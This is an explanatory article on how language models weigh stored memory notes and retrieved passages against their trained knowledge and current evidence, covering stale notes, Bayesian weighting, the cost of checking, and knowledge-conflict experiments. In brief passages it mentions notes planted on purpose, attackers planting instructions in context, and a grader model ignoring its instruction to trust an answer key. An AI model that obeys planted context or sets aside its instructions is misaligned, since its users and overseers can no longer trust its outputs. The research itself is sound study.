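# How language models weigh retrieved notes against their own knowledge and current facts

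## What a model can draw on, and when a stored note deserves trust

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on such models. To answer a factual question, an assistant can draw on what the model learned in training, which is stored in its weights, the numbers that determine how the network turns input into output. It can also use a note, a short record from an earlier session that the software gives the model again, or current evidence, which it gets by checking a calendar, a database or a web page. Usually these sources agree, or only one of them has relevant information. Conflicts between them matter more than they used to, because assistants now keep notes for years and act on them by booking rooms, sending mail and editing code.

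Suppose a visitor asks an assistant where this afternoon's meeting is. The calendar lists Room B, but a note from two months ago lists Room A. *The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) used a room booking with this same disagreement as a sample case in its test of outdated notes, and counted Room B as correct because the calendar held the current booking. Most people would also pick Room B without thinking about it, but the reasons for choosing it don't apply to every case in which a note disagrees with another source.

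### Weights, context and notes

Trained knowledge, which research papers mostly call parametric knowledge, is the information a model can give from its weights alone. Developers collect training text up to a date called the training cut-off, so the weights hold nothing about later events. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) describes retraining as a costly way to correct this knowledge, and supplying text when the question is asked as a way around gaps and outdated facts.

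The model's weights contain nothing specific about one afternoon's meeting, but they do contain useful general knowledge, such as that people move meetings and that a booking system usually determines where a meeting is held. Suppose instead that the meeting belongs to a public lecture series that a university has held in Room C for ten years, and that the training text included the university's web pages. Now the weights favour Room C, the note lists Room A and the calendar lists Room B.

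Everything outside the weights reaches the model as context, which is all the text it receives when it answers: the question, the developer's instructions, earlier turns of the conversation, documents, and the results of any tools. Kumari (2026) points out in *AI amnesia*, a newspaper explainer, that in a basic setup a model does not recall an earlier conversation by itself, so the application has to supply the old information again. A "memory" in such an application is therefore a piece of stored text, and retrieval selects some of that text and adds it to the context. A note that is not retrieved does not affect the answer, however accurate it is.

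Products differ in who writes the notes and when. The first version of ChatGPT's memory feature, from April 2024, wrote "saved memories" during a conversation, relying on strong cues such as a user's request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. According to *Dreaming*, OpenAI's 2026 account of its memory system, those items tend to become incorrect or irrelevant over time. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that goes through past chats and rewrites ChatGPT's notes about the user. The 2026 version changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources, and says ChatGPT looks for relevant context only when that is likely to improve a response.

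Anthropic's *Memory tool* documentation describes a simpler system for developers, in which the notes are ordinary files in a directory. In its example, a user asks for help with a customer service ticket. The model requests a listing of the directory, and the developer's application returns one showing a file of service guidelines and a file of refund policies. The model requests the guidelines, the application returns their text, and the model answers with that text in its context. The model can also create files, replace a line in a file or delete a file. Anthropic's software automatically instructs the model to view its memory directory before doing anything else and to record its progress as it works, because its context might reset at any moment.

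The model gets a stored note as a tool result, just as it would get a reading from a live calendar. Nothing in that format shows whether a line was written in August or produced by the calendar a second ago. The recommended directory listing has each file's size and path but no date. A developer can return more detail, but by default the model can learn a note's age only if whoever wrote the note put a date in the text. Anthropic advises periodically deleting files that haven't been accessed for a long time, which removes unused notes but not a wrong note that the model opens every morning.

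Anthropic also lets subscribers search their past chats with Claude. The search uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means fetching text and adding it to the context before the model answers. The retrieved text is part of an old conversation, and it can be as out of date as a note saved deliberately.

### Three kinds of disagreement

A knowledge conflict is a disagreement between a model's trained knowledge and its context, or between two parts of the context. When the context includes notes, these conflicts take three forms, each of which calls for different reasoning.

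In the lecture case, a note with Room A conflicts with trained knowledge that favours Room C. Augenstein calls this a context-memory conflict. The vocabulary is a trap for anyone who reads across the field, because "memory" there means the weights, while in work on assistants it means the stored note. Which side should win depends on how reliable each is about this sort of fact, and Augenstein regards the question of when context ought to override trained knowledge as underexplored. (Weights can also contain contradictory versions of one fact, absorbed from contradictory training text. She calls that an intra-memory conflict.)

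When the note lists Room A and the calendar lists Room B, the choice between them depends on more than general reliability. Both records may have been accurate when someone made them, but the calendar is the better source because its entry gives the current room.

Two notes can also contradict each other, as when one gives Room A and the other Room B. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding assistant, each session starts with a fresh context, and the software then loads instruction files written by users and notes Claude has written for itself. It loads the instruction files one after another, and none overrides the rest. If two instructions conflict, Claude "may pick one arbitrarily", so Anthropic advises users to review the files periodically and remove outdated or conflicting instructions. It is hard to see what else a model could do with two undated, unsourced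 lines, since the context lacks the information needed to choose between them.

Augenstein reports that conflicts with trained knowledge were rare in a dataset her group built from real evidence for checking claims, and she concludes that synthetic datasets exaggerate their importance. Her finding concerns retrieved documents. Conflicts may well be more common with a personal assistant's notes about rooms, trips and preferences, because these change much faster than most published facts. Experiments that construct a conflict for every question measure how a model handles conflicts, but not how often they occur in practice.

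### Wrong from the start, or out of date

A note listing a meeting in Room A can be wrong for different reasons. It may be stale, meaning that the meeting was in Room A when the assistant wrote the note, but the organiser later moved it. Or it may have been false from the start, because the assistant misread the calendar, a summary merged two meetings, or somebody planted the line on purpose. The final answer is wrong in every case, so scoring that answer alone cannot separate the causes.

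Stale notes and notes that were wrong from the start need different remedies. A note's age is evidence that it may be stale, but not that it was wrong when written. Catching an original error requires knowing the note's provenance, or where it came from. The kind of fact also matters. In a dataset that Augenstein describes, her group sorted facts into static ones, which have a single permanent answer, temporal ones, which change over time, and disputable ones, which depend on viewpoint. Only temporal facts can go stale in the strict sense, so a note that gets a person's birthplace wrong was wrong when someone wrote it.

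Some notes will predictably go out of date. In OpenAI's example, a user tells ChatGPT that they are in Singapore and want a dinner recommendation for that night. Later, back home in California, the user asks for take-out that is still open. ChatGPT relies on the stale note and suggests places in Singapore, where it is 5:19 on a Sunday morning. The system failed to keep track of when the trip ended.

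Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents that keep information from one session to the next (an agent being a model that takes actions through tools over several steps), set out what a well-kept note would contain. Their record has eight fields:

- the value itself, here "Room A";
- the authority that permits it to influence an action;
- its scope, meaning which users, tasks and times it covers;
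- its mutability, for instance whether anyone may revise it or whether it loses weight with time;
- its provenance, the chain of sources and transformations behind it;
- a handle linking it to the decisions it influenced, so that someone can undo them;
- its type, such as evidence, preference or commitment;
- a timestamp.

Most memory systems, in their account, explicitly record only the value. A model that receives just "Room A" has no date or source to help it judge whether to trust the note. Summarising makes this worse because it can reduce many dated and sourced episodes to one sentence that has neither.

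### Reliance and net harm

Hu and Ramachandran separate two quantities that are easy to run together. Stale-value reliance is the share of cases in which the model acts on the outdated value:

$$\text{reliance} = P(\text{action} = \text{stale value})$$

The change in accuracy compares the same model with and without the note:

$$\Delta = \text{accuracy with the note} - \text{accuracy without it}$$

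When $\Delta$ is negative, the note has done net harm, and the model would have done better with no note at all.

The net harm from a stale note depends as much on how accurate the model would have been without it as on how heavily the model relies on it. In tests with three answer options per question, Hu and Ramachandran gave open Qwen3 models stale notes and no other evidence. The largest of these models, with 8 billion parameters (small by current standards), chose the stale value every time. Its accuracy without the note was 0.37, close to the one in three expected from guessing, so the note could lower accuracy by at most 0.37. When the prompt also held the current value, the model's accuracy without a note was 1.00. Adding a stale note that the experimenters had made to look newer than the current value reduced accuracy to zero. The last row of the table increases the contrast with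 an invented case in which a model that always follows the note has to choose among ten equally likely rooms without a calendar.

| Situation | Accuracy without note | Accuracy with stale note | Reliance | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No current evidence, three options (8B model) | 0.37 | 0.00 | 1.00 | −0.37 |
| Current evidence present, note made to look newer (8B model) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
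| No current evidence, ten options (invented) | 0.10 | 0.00 | 1.00 | −0.10 |

Reliance on the notes is the same in every row, but net harm differs by a factor of ten. Net harm can't exceed the accuracy the model started with, so a small loss doesn't show that a model handles stale notes well. The model may have been guessing before it saw the notes.

Reliance also has to be compared with chance, since a model that ignores the note and guesses among three options will pick the stale value a third of the time. In the tests without current evidence, the four Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, had reliance between 0.92 and 1.00, so they were following the note. If accuracy had collapsed while reliance stayed near a third, confusion would have been the better explanation.

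### What the right weight would be

We can call reliance excessive only if we have some idea of the right amount. A worked example with invented figures gives a rough standard.

Start with trained knowledge against a source. Only Room B and Room C are possible for the lecture. From its weights the model gives Room C a probability of 80%. A source that is right 95% of the time has Room B. If the lecture is in Room B, the source has a 95% chance of giving Room B; if it is in Room C, the source gives Room B only by mistake, with a chance of 5%. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of those chances:

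$$\frac{P(B)}{P(C)} = \frac{0.20}{0.80} \times \frac{0.95}{0.05} = 0.25 \times 19 = 4.75$$

Odds of 4.75 to 1 equal a probability of 4.75 / 5.75, or about 83%. The model should switch to Room B but still give Room C a 17% chance. With a source that is right 80% of the time, the odds are even, and with one that is right 60% of the time, Room B gets only 27%. So when choosing between two answers, the model should favor the one from the more reliable source, with a confidence that depends on how much more reliable that source is.

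This calculation assumes that the model's 80% is calibrated, meaning that answers to which it gives 80% are correct four times in five, and that the source's 95% holds for questions of this type. It also assumes that the two err independently. If the source copied the room from an old web page that was also in the training data, its agreement with the model would add nothing. Nor would agreement between two notes that came from the same remark in a chat. The restriction to two answers has little effect on the result. With four possible rooms, and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, the source's answer gets about 80% instead of 83%.

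For the note, age comes in. Suppose room assignments of this sort change every 200 days on average, at a constant rate, and never change back. The chance that a correct note has gone stale after $t$ days is

$$P(\text{stale}) = 1 - e^{-t/200}$$

For a 60-day-old note this is 1 − exp(−0.3), about 26%. After one week it is 3%, and after 200 days it is 63%. If 5% of notes are also wrong from the start, the chance that the 60-day-old note is wrong today rises to about 30%. A note's age is measured from its last confirmation. If somebody had confirmed the note on day 50, the chance that it was stale on day 60 would be 5%, so a timestamp should record the latest check as well as the first writing.

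A constant rate suits facts that change without warning, but not the Singapore trip. A note about the trip is very unlikely to be stale before the flight home and almost certain to be stale afterwards, so a recorded end date works better than any formula.

The two steps can be combined. Suppose the note was correct when written, there is a 74% chance that Room A still holds, and a calendar that is right 95% of the time shows Room B. If these are the only possible rooms, the odds for Room B are 0.26 / 0.74 × 19, about 6.6 to 1, or a probability of 87%. This supports the intuition that the calendar should be trusted over the note, though a fresher note or a badly kept calendar would weaken the case.

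### When a check is worth its cost

Often the calendar is not yet in the context, and the assistant has to decide whether to open it. Verification means looking up the source or the present state before relying on a note. The corresponding step for a derived result is recomputation. If the note were "Room A is the largest free room", the assistant could work that out again from the list of bookings.

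Suppose going to the wrong room wastes 30 minutes and checking the calendar takes one. Acting on the 60-day-old note without checking loses an expected 0.26 × 30, or about 7.8 minutes. If the calendar is always right, a one-minute check removes that risk, so the assistant should check. Decision analysts call the 7.8 minutes the value of perfect information, which is the most time that a decision maker who cares only about expected time should spend to learn the answer before choosing.

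A reliable check is worthwhile when the probability of error times the time an error would waste exceeds the time the check takes. For a one-minute check and a 30-minute error, the threshold is 1/30, or 3.3%, and the note's probability of error passes it after about seven days. If the check took ten minutes, perhaps because the assistant had to ask a busy colleague, the threshold would be one in three, which the note reaches only after 81 days, so the assistant should act on the 60-day-old note without checking. An imperfect check still helps because, with a calendar that is right 95% of the time, the expected time lost to error falls from 7.8 minutes to 1.5, a saving of 6.3 minutes before subtracting the time the check takes.

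All this assumes that whoever checks a note will act on the result, which is the weak assumption for a language model. In the middle row of the table, the correct value was already in the prompt and checking it took no extra work, yet the model followed the note every time.

Research has paid more attention to retrieving notes than to checking them. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues coded, 269 deal with retrieval and 87 with validation, the step where a system would confirm that a record is still worth using. They call validation "the missing gate". The counts are, by their own description, scoping estimates rather than a census of the field.

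OpenAI's dreaming does part of the work between conversations by rewriting notes before anyone needs them. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, OpenAI's own score for "long-term accuracy" rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026. Background rewriting suits facts that change predictably with the date, but it can't pick up that an organiser moved this afternoon's meeting unless the news reached a chat or a connected app.

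In decision theory, extra information can never lower the expected payoff of an ideal decision maker, who is free to ignore it. A model that weighed its notes correctly would therefore suffer no net harm on average across all the notes it meets, good and bad. Researchers who test only with stale notes will record a loss even for a sensible policy of following notes that are usually right.

Without current evidence in the prompt, a note that was still correct raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 0.37 to 1.00, a gain of 0.63, while a stale note lowered it by 0.37. If 26% of notes are stale, following every note raises accuracy by an average of 0.74 × 0.63 − 0.26 × 0.37, or about 0.37. With current evidence, a correct note adds nothing because accuracy is already 1.00. In the worst case, where every stale note looks newer than the calendar, following every note then lowers accuracy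 by 0.26 on average.

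## Question-answering experiments: supplied text against trained knowledge

Researchers were studying conflicts between supplied text and trained knowledge years before assistants kept notes, mostly by asking models factual quiz questions. These quizzes leave out much of what makes a real note hard to judge, because the true answer stays the same throughout the test, the passage usually has no date, and the model can't check a calendar. The experiments are therefore closest to the lecture case, in which a line of text gives Room A and the weights favour Room C.

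### The standard design

Researchers first ask the model a question with nothing else in the context. They use the reply, called the closed-book answer, as a proxy for the model's trained knowledge. They then ask again with a passage that supports a different answer, and record whether the new reply matches the passage, the closed-book answer or neither.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, added several checks to this design. In one example, a model is asked who the chief scientist of Google DeepMind is. It answers Demis Hassabis and writes a short background passage in support. (Hassabis is the chief executive, but the researchers kept wrong closed-book answers because these also come from the model's weights.) The researchers then replace Hassabis with Jeff Dean and have ChatGPT write a passage supporting Dean. Another model checks that each passage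 supports its answer. Next, they show the first model its own passage and drop the question if its answer changes, since a change means the original answer was not firm. On one question set, between 2% and 17% of answers changed at this step, depending on the model. In the final test, the model reads the passage about Dean and picks Hassabis, Dean or "uncertain".

Most of these studies report a memorization ratio, which Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, defined as

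$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of replies that repeat the original answer despite the passage, and $p_s$ is the share that give the substitute answer from the passage. If a model gives the original answer to 30 questions out of 100, the substitute to 50 and something else to 20, the ratio is 30/(30 + 50), or 37.5%. The ratio excludes the other 20 replies, although a conflict that leads a model to a third, wrong answer also does harm.

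### From stubborn models to receptive ones

Longpre and colleagues tested T5, an early Google language model that they had trained to answer questions from retrieved passages. Their program created conflicts by replacing the answer in a passage with another name. In one example, an edited passage about the First World War said that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, but the model still answered Germany. The researchers counted only questions that the model got right with the unedited text.

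After training on Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, T5 rarely gave the substitute answer in more than half of cases, and it gave the original answer in up to 20%. After training on questions about news articles, it gave the original answer in up to 75% of cases. Many other replies matched neither answer. For example, after reading that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", the model translated it as "the oiled bird".

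The model's tendency to keep memorized answers came partly from having seen the questions in training. In one version of the model, the memorization ratio was 29.5% on questions from the training set and 1.5% on new questions whose answers had never come up in training. Longpre and colleagues also found that T5 ignored passages more often after training with poorly matched ones, which makes sense if those passages had seldom helped it answer questions.

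Xie and colleagues then tested ChatGPT, GPT-4 and six other models, and got both results from the same models by changing how they made the false passage. When they used search and replace, which produced a text that called London the capital of the USA and placed the Washington Monument there, the models tended to keep their own answers. When ChatGPT wrote the false passage from scratch, the models nearly always accepted it. Given two such passages and none supporting their own answer, ChatGPT had a memorization ratio of 3.7% and GPT-4 had one of 8.9%. The models probably accepted these passages because they were coherent, whereas swapping a name leaves the details around it unchanged. But ChatGPT's passages could also claim false authority, as in one that named Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France and cited the French government's website.

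When the context held one passage for each answer, GPT-4's ratio rose to 65%. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias. The label seems harsh, because two equally reliable passages that disagree cancel out under Bayes' rule, and a careful reader would then return to their earlier belief. Sensitivity to the order of the passages is harder to defend. Llama2-7B, a small open model, kept its own answer 33% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 83% of the time when the contradicting passage came first.

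More evidence on one side didn't always determine a model's answer either. GPT-4 kept its answer about half the time when two passages contradicted it and one supported it. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, altered every passage their question-answering model received and still found a memorization ratio of 2% to 15%.

### Confidence and implausible values

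A model can get a perfect score on a test made only of false passages by ignoring everything it reads. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, therefore included cases where the passage was right and the model wrong. They collected more than 1,200 questions on drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, and altered the answer in each source text by varying amounts. For most numerical answers, they multiplied the true value by factors from 0.1 to 10. Changes to names ranged from slight to comical, so Bob Green might become Rob Greene or Blob Lawnface.

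One question asks for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, for agitation in adults. The reference answer is 30 mg.

| Dose given in the passage | GPT-4o's reply |
|---|---|
| No passage | 20 mg |
| 3 mg | 20 mg |
| 12 mg | 20 mg |
| 30 mg (correct) | 30 mg |
| 45 mg | 45 mg |
| 300 mg | 20 mg |

GPT-4o's own answer was wrong, but it answered correctly when given the correct passage. It also rejected the most extreme values. However, it accepted 45 mg, one and a half times the 30 mg maximum, and a real document is more likely to contain an error of that size than one as large as 300 mg.

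Across the whole set, models followed a passage less often the further its value lay from the truth. They also followed it less often when they had been more confident in their closed-book answer, which Wu and colleagues measured by the probability the model gave to the answer's words. Both effects are in the direction Bayes' rule requires. Longpre and colleagues had found a similar effect with nonsense edits. When they replaced a number or date with a name or other text, T5 kept its original answer at least 83% of the time on questions like those it had trained on.

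The models differed most in how they handled false passages. When only the passage was right, GPT-4o and Claude Opus each followed it about 90% of the time. When only the trained answer was right, GPT-4o still took the passage's value in 61% of cases, compared with 31% for Claude Opus. (The paper's running text gives a context bias of 15.7% for Opus.) Opus was therefore better at rejecting false passages, with almost no loss in its use of correct ones.

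Most questions in the set had ten altered versions for each correct one, whereas a medical reference work is nearly always right, so the 61% doesn't measure how much harm GPT-4o would do in use. Adding four more documents to the context made models less likely to copy the false value but also lowered their overall accuracy.

### Measuring how far an answer moves

The memorization ratio measures which answer the model gives, but not how much the passage influenced it. In *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) note that a ratio near zero can mean either that a model had learned the original answer and abandoned it, or that it had never learned the answer. They instead use graded scores, persuasion for a passage and susceptibility for a question about a person, place or thing.

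The idea behind such scores is easiest to see with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure in information theory of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. Write $p(a)$ for the probability a model gives to answer $a$ without the passage and $p(a \mid c)$ for the probability with passage $c$. The shift is

$$D(c) = \sum_a p(a \mid c)\,\log_2 \frac{p(a \mid c)}{p(a)}$$

and its average over many passages indicates how easily text can move the model on that question:

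$$S = \sum_c p(c)\,D(c)$$

Suppose a model gives the original answer a probability of 80%, the substitute 10% and everything else 10%. After it reads the passage, it gives the original 10% and the substitute 80%, a shift of 0.8 × 3 − 0.1 × 3, or 2.1 bits. Suppose a second model already gave the substitute 80% and the passage doesn't change its probabilities, so its shift is zero. Both models answer with the substitute and have a memorization ratio of zero, even though the passage changed only the first model's probabilities.

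The two kinds of measure can also differ on which answers supplied text changes easily, so a finding that models "resist" text depends partly on the measure used. Du and colleagues found that for open questions, susceptibility mostly fell as the memorization ratio rose, as expected, but for closed questions it mostly rose.

### The same conflict in different tasks

Nearly all these experiments used one task, answering a question from a passage. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) kept the conflict fixed and changed the task. They first asked each model to choose between two answers to a question, using several wordings, and kept only the questions it answered consistently. Then they gave it a passage that agreed with its answer, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it absurdly. For example, if a model attributed the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a boulder, a plausible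 contradiction would attribute them to the pull of Mars's gravity, and an absurd one to a dance party.

The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. The copying row shows word overlap, and the other rows show the percentage of exactly correct choices.

| Task | Passage agrees | Plausible contradiction | Plausible, with an explanation | Absurd contradiction |
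|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the relevant sentence | 78.4 | 79.5 | 82.8 | 81.2 |
| Answer from the passage only | 87.4 | 70.2 | 85.5 | 41.6 |
| Answer from own knowledge only | 76.7 | 25.7 | 4.1 | 48.4 |
| Combine both sources | 84.3 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 6.8 |

Contradictions between the passage and the model's trained knowledge hardly affected copying. In the other tasks, the source the model was supposed to ignore still affected its answers. Adding an explanation to the contradicting passage helped when the model was supposed to use the passage, but nearly eliminated its trained answers when it was supposed to use its own knowledge. GPT-5.2, the only proprietary model in the main comparison, had the same problem. When told to use its own knowledge, it scored 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 33.7% with a plausible contradiction and 71.8% with an absurd one.

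The last row of the table is the most discouraging for anyone building an assistant. The instructions allowed more than one answer, and the correct response to a contradiction was to select both sides. The five open models scored between 0% and 2.1% on plausible contradictions because they almost always picked one side and left out the disagreement.

Some of these drops make the models look worse than they were. In the own-knowledge task, a reply counted as correct if it matched the model's trained answer, whether or not that answer was true. The plausible contradictions came from existing collections in which real sources support more than one answer, so GPT-5.2 may sometimes have switched to an equally good answer. Mistral-7B also broke the pattern in a side test on the wording of instructions. With neutral wording, it was more accurate at answering from the passage alone when the passage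 plausibly contradicted its trained knowledge (57.5%) than when the passage agreed with it (44.8%). Sun and colleagues take that test as confirming their ordering, but on this task the order was reversed.

### Can the conditions predict the outcome?

If the task matters this much, the older results may not have conflicted. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, argues that they came from different situations. When a model sees only a passage, the outcome should depend on the passage's quality. When the model's trained answer also competes, for instance because the model has just stated it, the outcome should depend on how well training established the fact. When the task names the source to use, that instruction should override both factors.

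To test this, Jeripity Venkata took 450 questions, mostly about films and other creative works, and sorted them by how many people read each subject's Wikipedia page. The false document was a single sentence, such as one naming David Nutter as the director of a film that Gus Trikonis directed. The table shows how often five models followed the false document. The last two columns come from a smaller run with 100 questions.

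| Model | Sentence alone | After the model's own answer | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 100% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 100% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 100% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 100% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 100% | 70.8% |

The instructions clearly had an effect, at least for the three proprietary models. But the own-knowledge prompt also warned that the document might contain errors, which made the source seem less reliable, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of changing the task.

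There is decent support for the claim about well-established facts. Once Claude had given its own answer, it switched to the false one on 95% of the obscure questions and 72% of the popular ones. The gap was 24 percentage points for GPT-5.5, 31 for Llama and 21 for DeepSeek. Gemini's was 1.5 points and didn't pass all the statistical checks. It is less clear why models switched less often overall after giving their own answer. The two-turn prompt put the model's answer into the conversation, but it also added the words "New source disagrees", which were missing from the single-sentence test. Either change could make a model more careful. DeepSeek's low two-turn figure is partly due to replies that gave neither answer, about a quarter of the total.

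Jeripity Venkata's false sentences were all equally blunt, so the experiment did not test the claim about passage quality. Jeripity Venkata lists this among the limitations and relies instead on the contrast between Longpre and Xie, but those two studies also used different models and different training. Xie's comparison of edited and freshly written passages is much better evidence for the claim because it held the models constant.

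Llama fits the scheme less well. It followed a lone sentence 95% of the time on obscure questions but 72% on popular ones, although under the scheme popularity shouldn't matter much when the sentence is supplied alone. The paper's explanation is that Llama's knowledge was strong enough to compete with the sentence without being prompted. That may be true, but then nobody can tell in advance which situation a question belongs to, so the scheme is more useful for sorting past experiments than for predicting new ones.

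Llama resisted the false sentence more often when its own earlier answer had been right. In a version where the prompt reminded it of that answer, it followed the false sentence on 57% of the questions it had got right and 83% of those it had got wrong. The other four models showed no significant difference between the two groups.

### Facts that change

The questions most relevant to an assistant's notes are about facts that go out of date. Augenstein's group built DynamicQA, a dataset of static, temporal and disputable facts, and Augenstein reports that altered passages swayed models more on static facts than on changing ones. The reverse would be better, since a passage about a changing fact may well be newer than the model's training data. How often a fact changes predicted a model's resistance to the passage better than the fact's popularity did.

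The effect is modest. Jeripity Venkata quotes a correlation of magnitude 0.27 from the original study, compared with 0.10 for popularity. A correlation of 0.27 accounts for about 7% of the variation. In his own check, he found no link between resistance and how often editors had revised the subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database. But his questions were about facts such as a film's director, and frequent edits to a film's entry seldom mean that its director has changed.

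This result also seems to conflict with ClashEval, where less confident models followed the passage more. Training text about a fact that changes contains several versions of it, which should leave a model less certain and more likely to follow the passage. The measure might explain part of the conflict. DynamicQA scores how far a passage shifts the model's probabilities, using an adaptation of Du and colleagues' persuasion score. A model trained on both the old and the new value may already give some probability to each, so the shift is smaller even if the model ends up with the passage's answer. That is a guess, but Augenstein also concludes that the field needs better measures of conflict within the weights.

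If the finding does carry over to a model's answers, the assistant could do badly on the lecture series. Room assignments change, and the model might answer Room C from its training when it should use the notice. This afternoon's one-off meeting is different because the model's weights contain no room assignment for it.

### Obedience or belief

When a model answers "Taiwan" after reading that the United States declared war on Taiwan, it may be following its prompt without believing the claim. Xie instructed the models to answer from the evidence. Wu and colleagues used a prompt modelled on popular software for retrieval systems, where the user normally wants an answer from the documents.

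The clearest evidence for this reading comes from changing the instructions while keeping the same sentence in the prompt. Claude gave the false director every time when told to use the document, but only 7.6% of the time when told to use its own knowledge, so the trained answer was still available when Claude answered from the document.

Instruction-following can't be the whole explanation. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell by more than half when it was given a plausible passage, even though it was told to ignore it. DeepSeek followed the false sentence on 71% of questions when told not to use it. Xie and colleagues also tested passages irrelevant to the question. Llama2-7B gave an answer drawn from these passages 92% of the time and its own answer 6% of the time. ChatGPT mostly replied that it was uncertain, which is reasonable because it was told to answer from the evidence and the passages contained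 none.

A model used as a grader can also ignore its instructions, which can distort the measurements. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o grade answers against a key and told it to assume the key was right. In one case, the question was whether you can treat a toothache at home without a dentist, and the supplied passage recommended motor oil and sandpaper. The tested model repeated the passage, which matched the key's "yes", but GPT-4o marked the answer wrong because the advice was dangerous. On 50 answers, GPT-4o's agreement with human graders was 0.79 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement, while the humans agreed with each other at 0.90. A study that uses one model to grade how another handles conflicts may partly be measuring the grader's own trained knowledge.

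The fix for an assistant that repeats an old note depends on whether it is following the prompt or treating the note as true. If it repeats the note because the prompt presents it as authoritative, a developer can change the prompt. If the note still influences the answer after a warning, rewording the prompt will have a limited effect.

### Edited passages and real ones

Because substitution keeps the question and most of the text the same, a change in the answer must come from the edit. Real retrieved text doesn't allow such a clean comparison, because a false web page also differs from a true one in its author, date, style and much else.

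But swapping names can make a passage read less naturally. In Longpre and colleagues' study, human graders judged that 84% of passages with an ordinary name swap read naturally, compared with 98% of the originals. The new name can also clash with the rest of the passage. A model that rejects "Taiwan" may do so more because the passage mentions the Washington Monument than because of its knowledge of history. Genuine mistakes often fit their surroundings, so a stale note about Room A would contain no such clue.

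Conflicts between the supplied text and a model's trained knowledge were rare in DRUID, a dataset of real evidence built by Augenstein's group. Augenstein also reports that models rejected realistic text less than synthetic tests suggest. The models relied more on fact-checking articles, which tend to be direct and assertive, and on evidence published after the claim. They used long documents less faithfully. No single feature of the text predicted when a model would fail to use it.

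Sun and colleagues describe similar work by Kortukov and colleagues, who used real documents and found that models corrected their answers more reliably than expected from synthetic tests. However, a model was more likely to keep its original wrong answer if that answer appeared anywhere in the document. This could matter for notes, since an update such as "moved from Room A to Room B" contains the old value.

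An assistant's note is often more like Jeripity Venkata's test sentence than like a web page, because it is short and assertive and rarely cites a source. Four of his five models accepted such a sentence at least 96% of the time when nothing else was in the context. If an assistant's notes are mostly correct, accepting them this readily would usually help.

### Training a model to use both sources

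Longpre and colleagues also tried to stop the model from giving memorised answers that contradicted the passage. They added edited passages to the training set and marked the substituted answer as correct, so a memorised answer counted as wrong. The memorization ratio on the training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. Accuracy on unedited passages rose from 32.9% to 40.0% for new questions with unfamiliar answers, and from 21.4% to 25.8% for news questions, which the model hadn't trained on. On the questions it had trained on, accuracy fell from 70.9% to 64.9%.

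This method teaches a model to follow the passage every time. That suited T5, which ignored good passages, but it would make things worse for GPT-4o, which already accepted most false values in ClashEval. Sun and colleagues add that an attacker can more easily control a model that blindly follows its context by planting instructions there.

Newer methods try to balance trained knowledge against supplied text. Knowledgeable-R1, which Hao Wu and colleagues presented in 2025, uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. Jeripity Venkata says the method trains several policies, or ways of answering, so that the model explicitly learns to arbitrate between its trained knowledge and the context. He takes this as a sign that training can teach a model the distinction his own paper draws between situations. Wu, Wu and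 Zou did not change the model's weights. They used the probabilities a model gives to its answers to help choose between the sources, and report better accuracy when the retrieved text conflicted with the model's own answer.

No technique for managing context has been clearly best so far, according to Augenstein's summary of her group's comparison, which ranged from simple prompts to direct changes in a model's internal activity. Part of the difficulty is choosing training examples. A model learns to ignore supplied text if it trains only on false passages, and to copy it if it trains only on true ones. To learn when to do each, it needs both kinds of passage and a clue that distinguishes them, such as a date, a source or an impossible value.

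## What inside the model and in its training tips the choice

Quiz experiments record which answer a model gives, but not what inside the network produced it. To find out, some researchers alter parts of the computation in open models, whose weights anyone can download, and check whether the answer changes. Others train small models from scratch on text they wrote themselves, so they know exactly which facts the text contains and how often each one appears.

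### How researchers look inside

A language model passes its prompt through a stack of layers and then scores every possible next token, which can be a word or a piece of one. At each position in the text, the model holds a long list of numbers called activations, and each layer adds its output to those numbers. A layer often has a dozen or more attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions to later ones. Feed-forward blocks work on one position at a time, and earlier research traced much of a model's recall of facts to them.

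Because the final list is the sum of everything the layers added, researchers can calculate how much each head contributed to a word's score. If a head adds 3 to the score of "Warsaw" and 1 to that of "London", it favours Warsaw by 2. To check whether the answer depends on the head, they multiply its output by a factor and run the model again. A factor of zero switches the head off, 2 doubles its effect and a negative factor reverses it.

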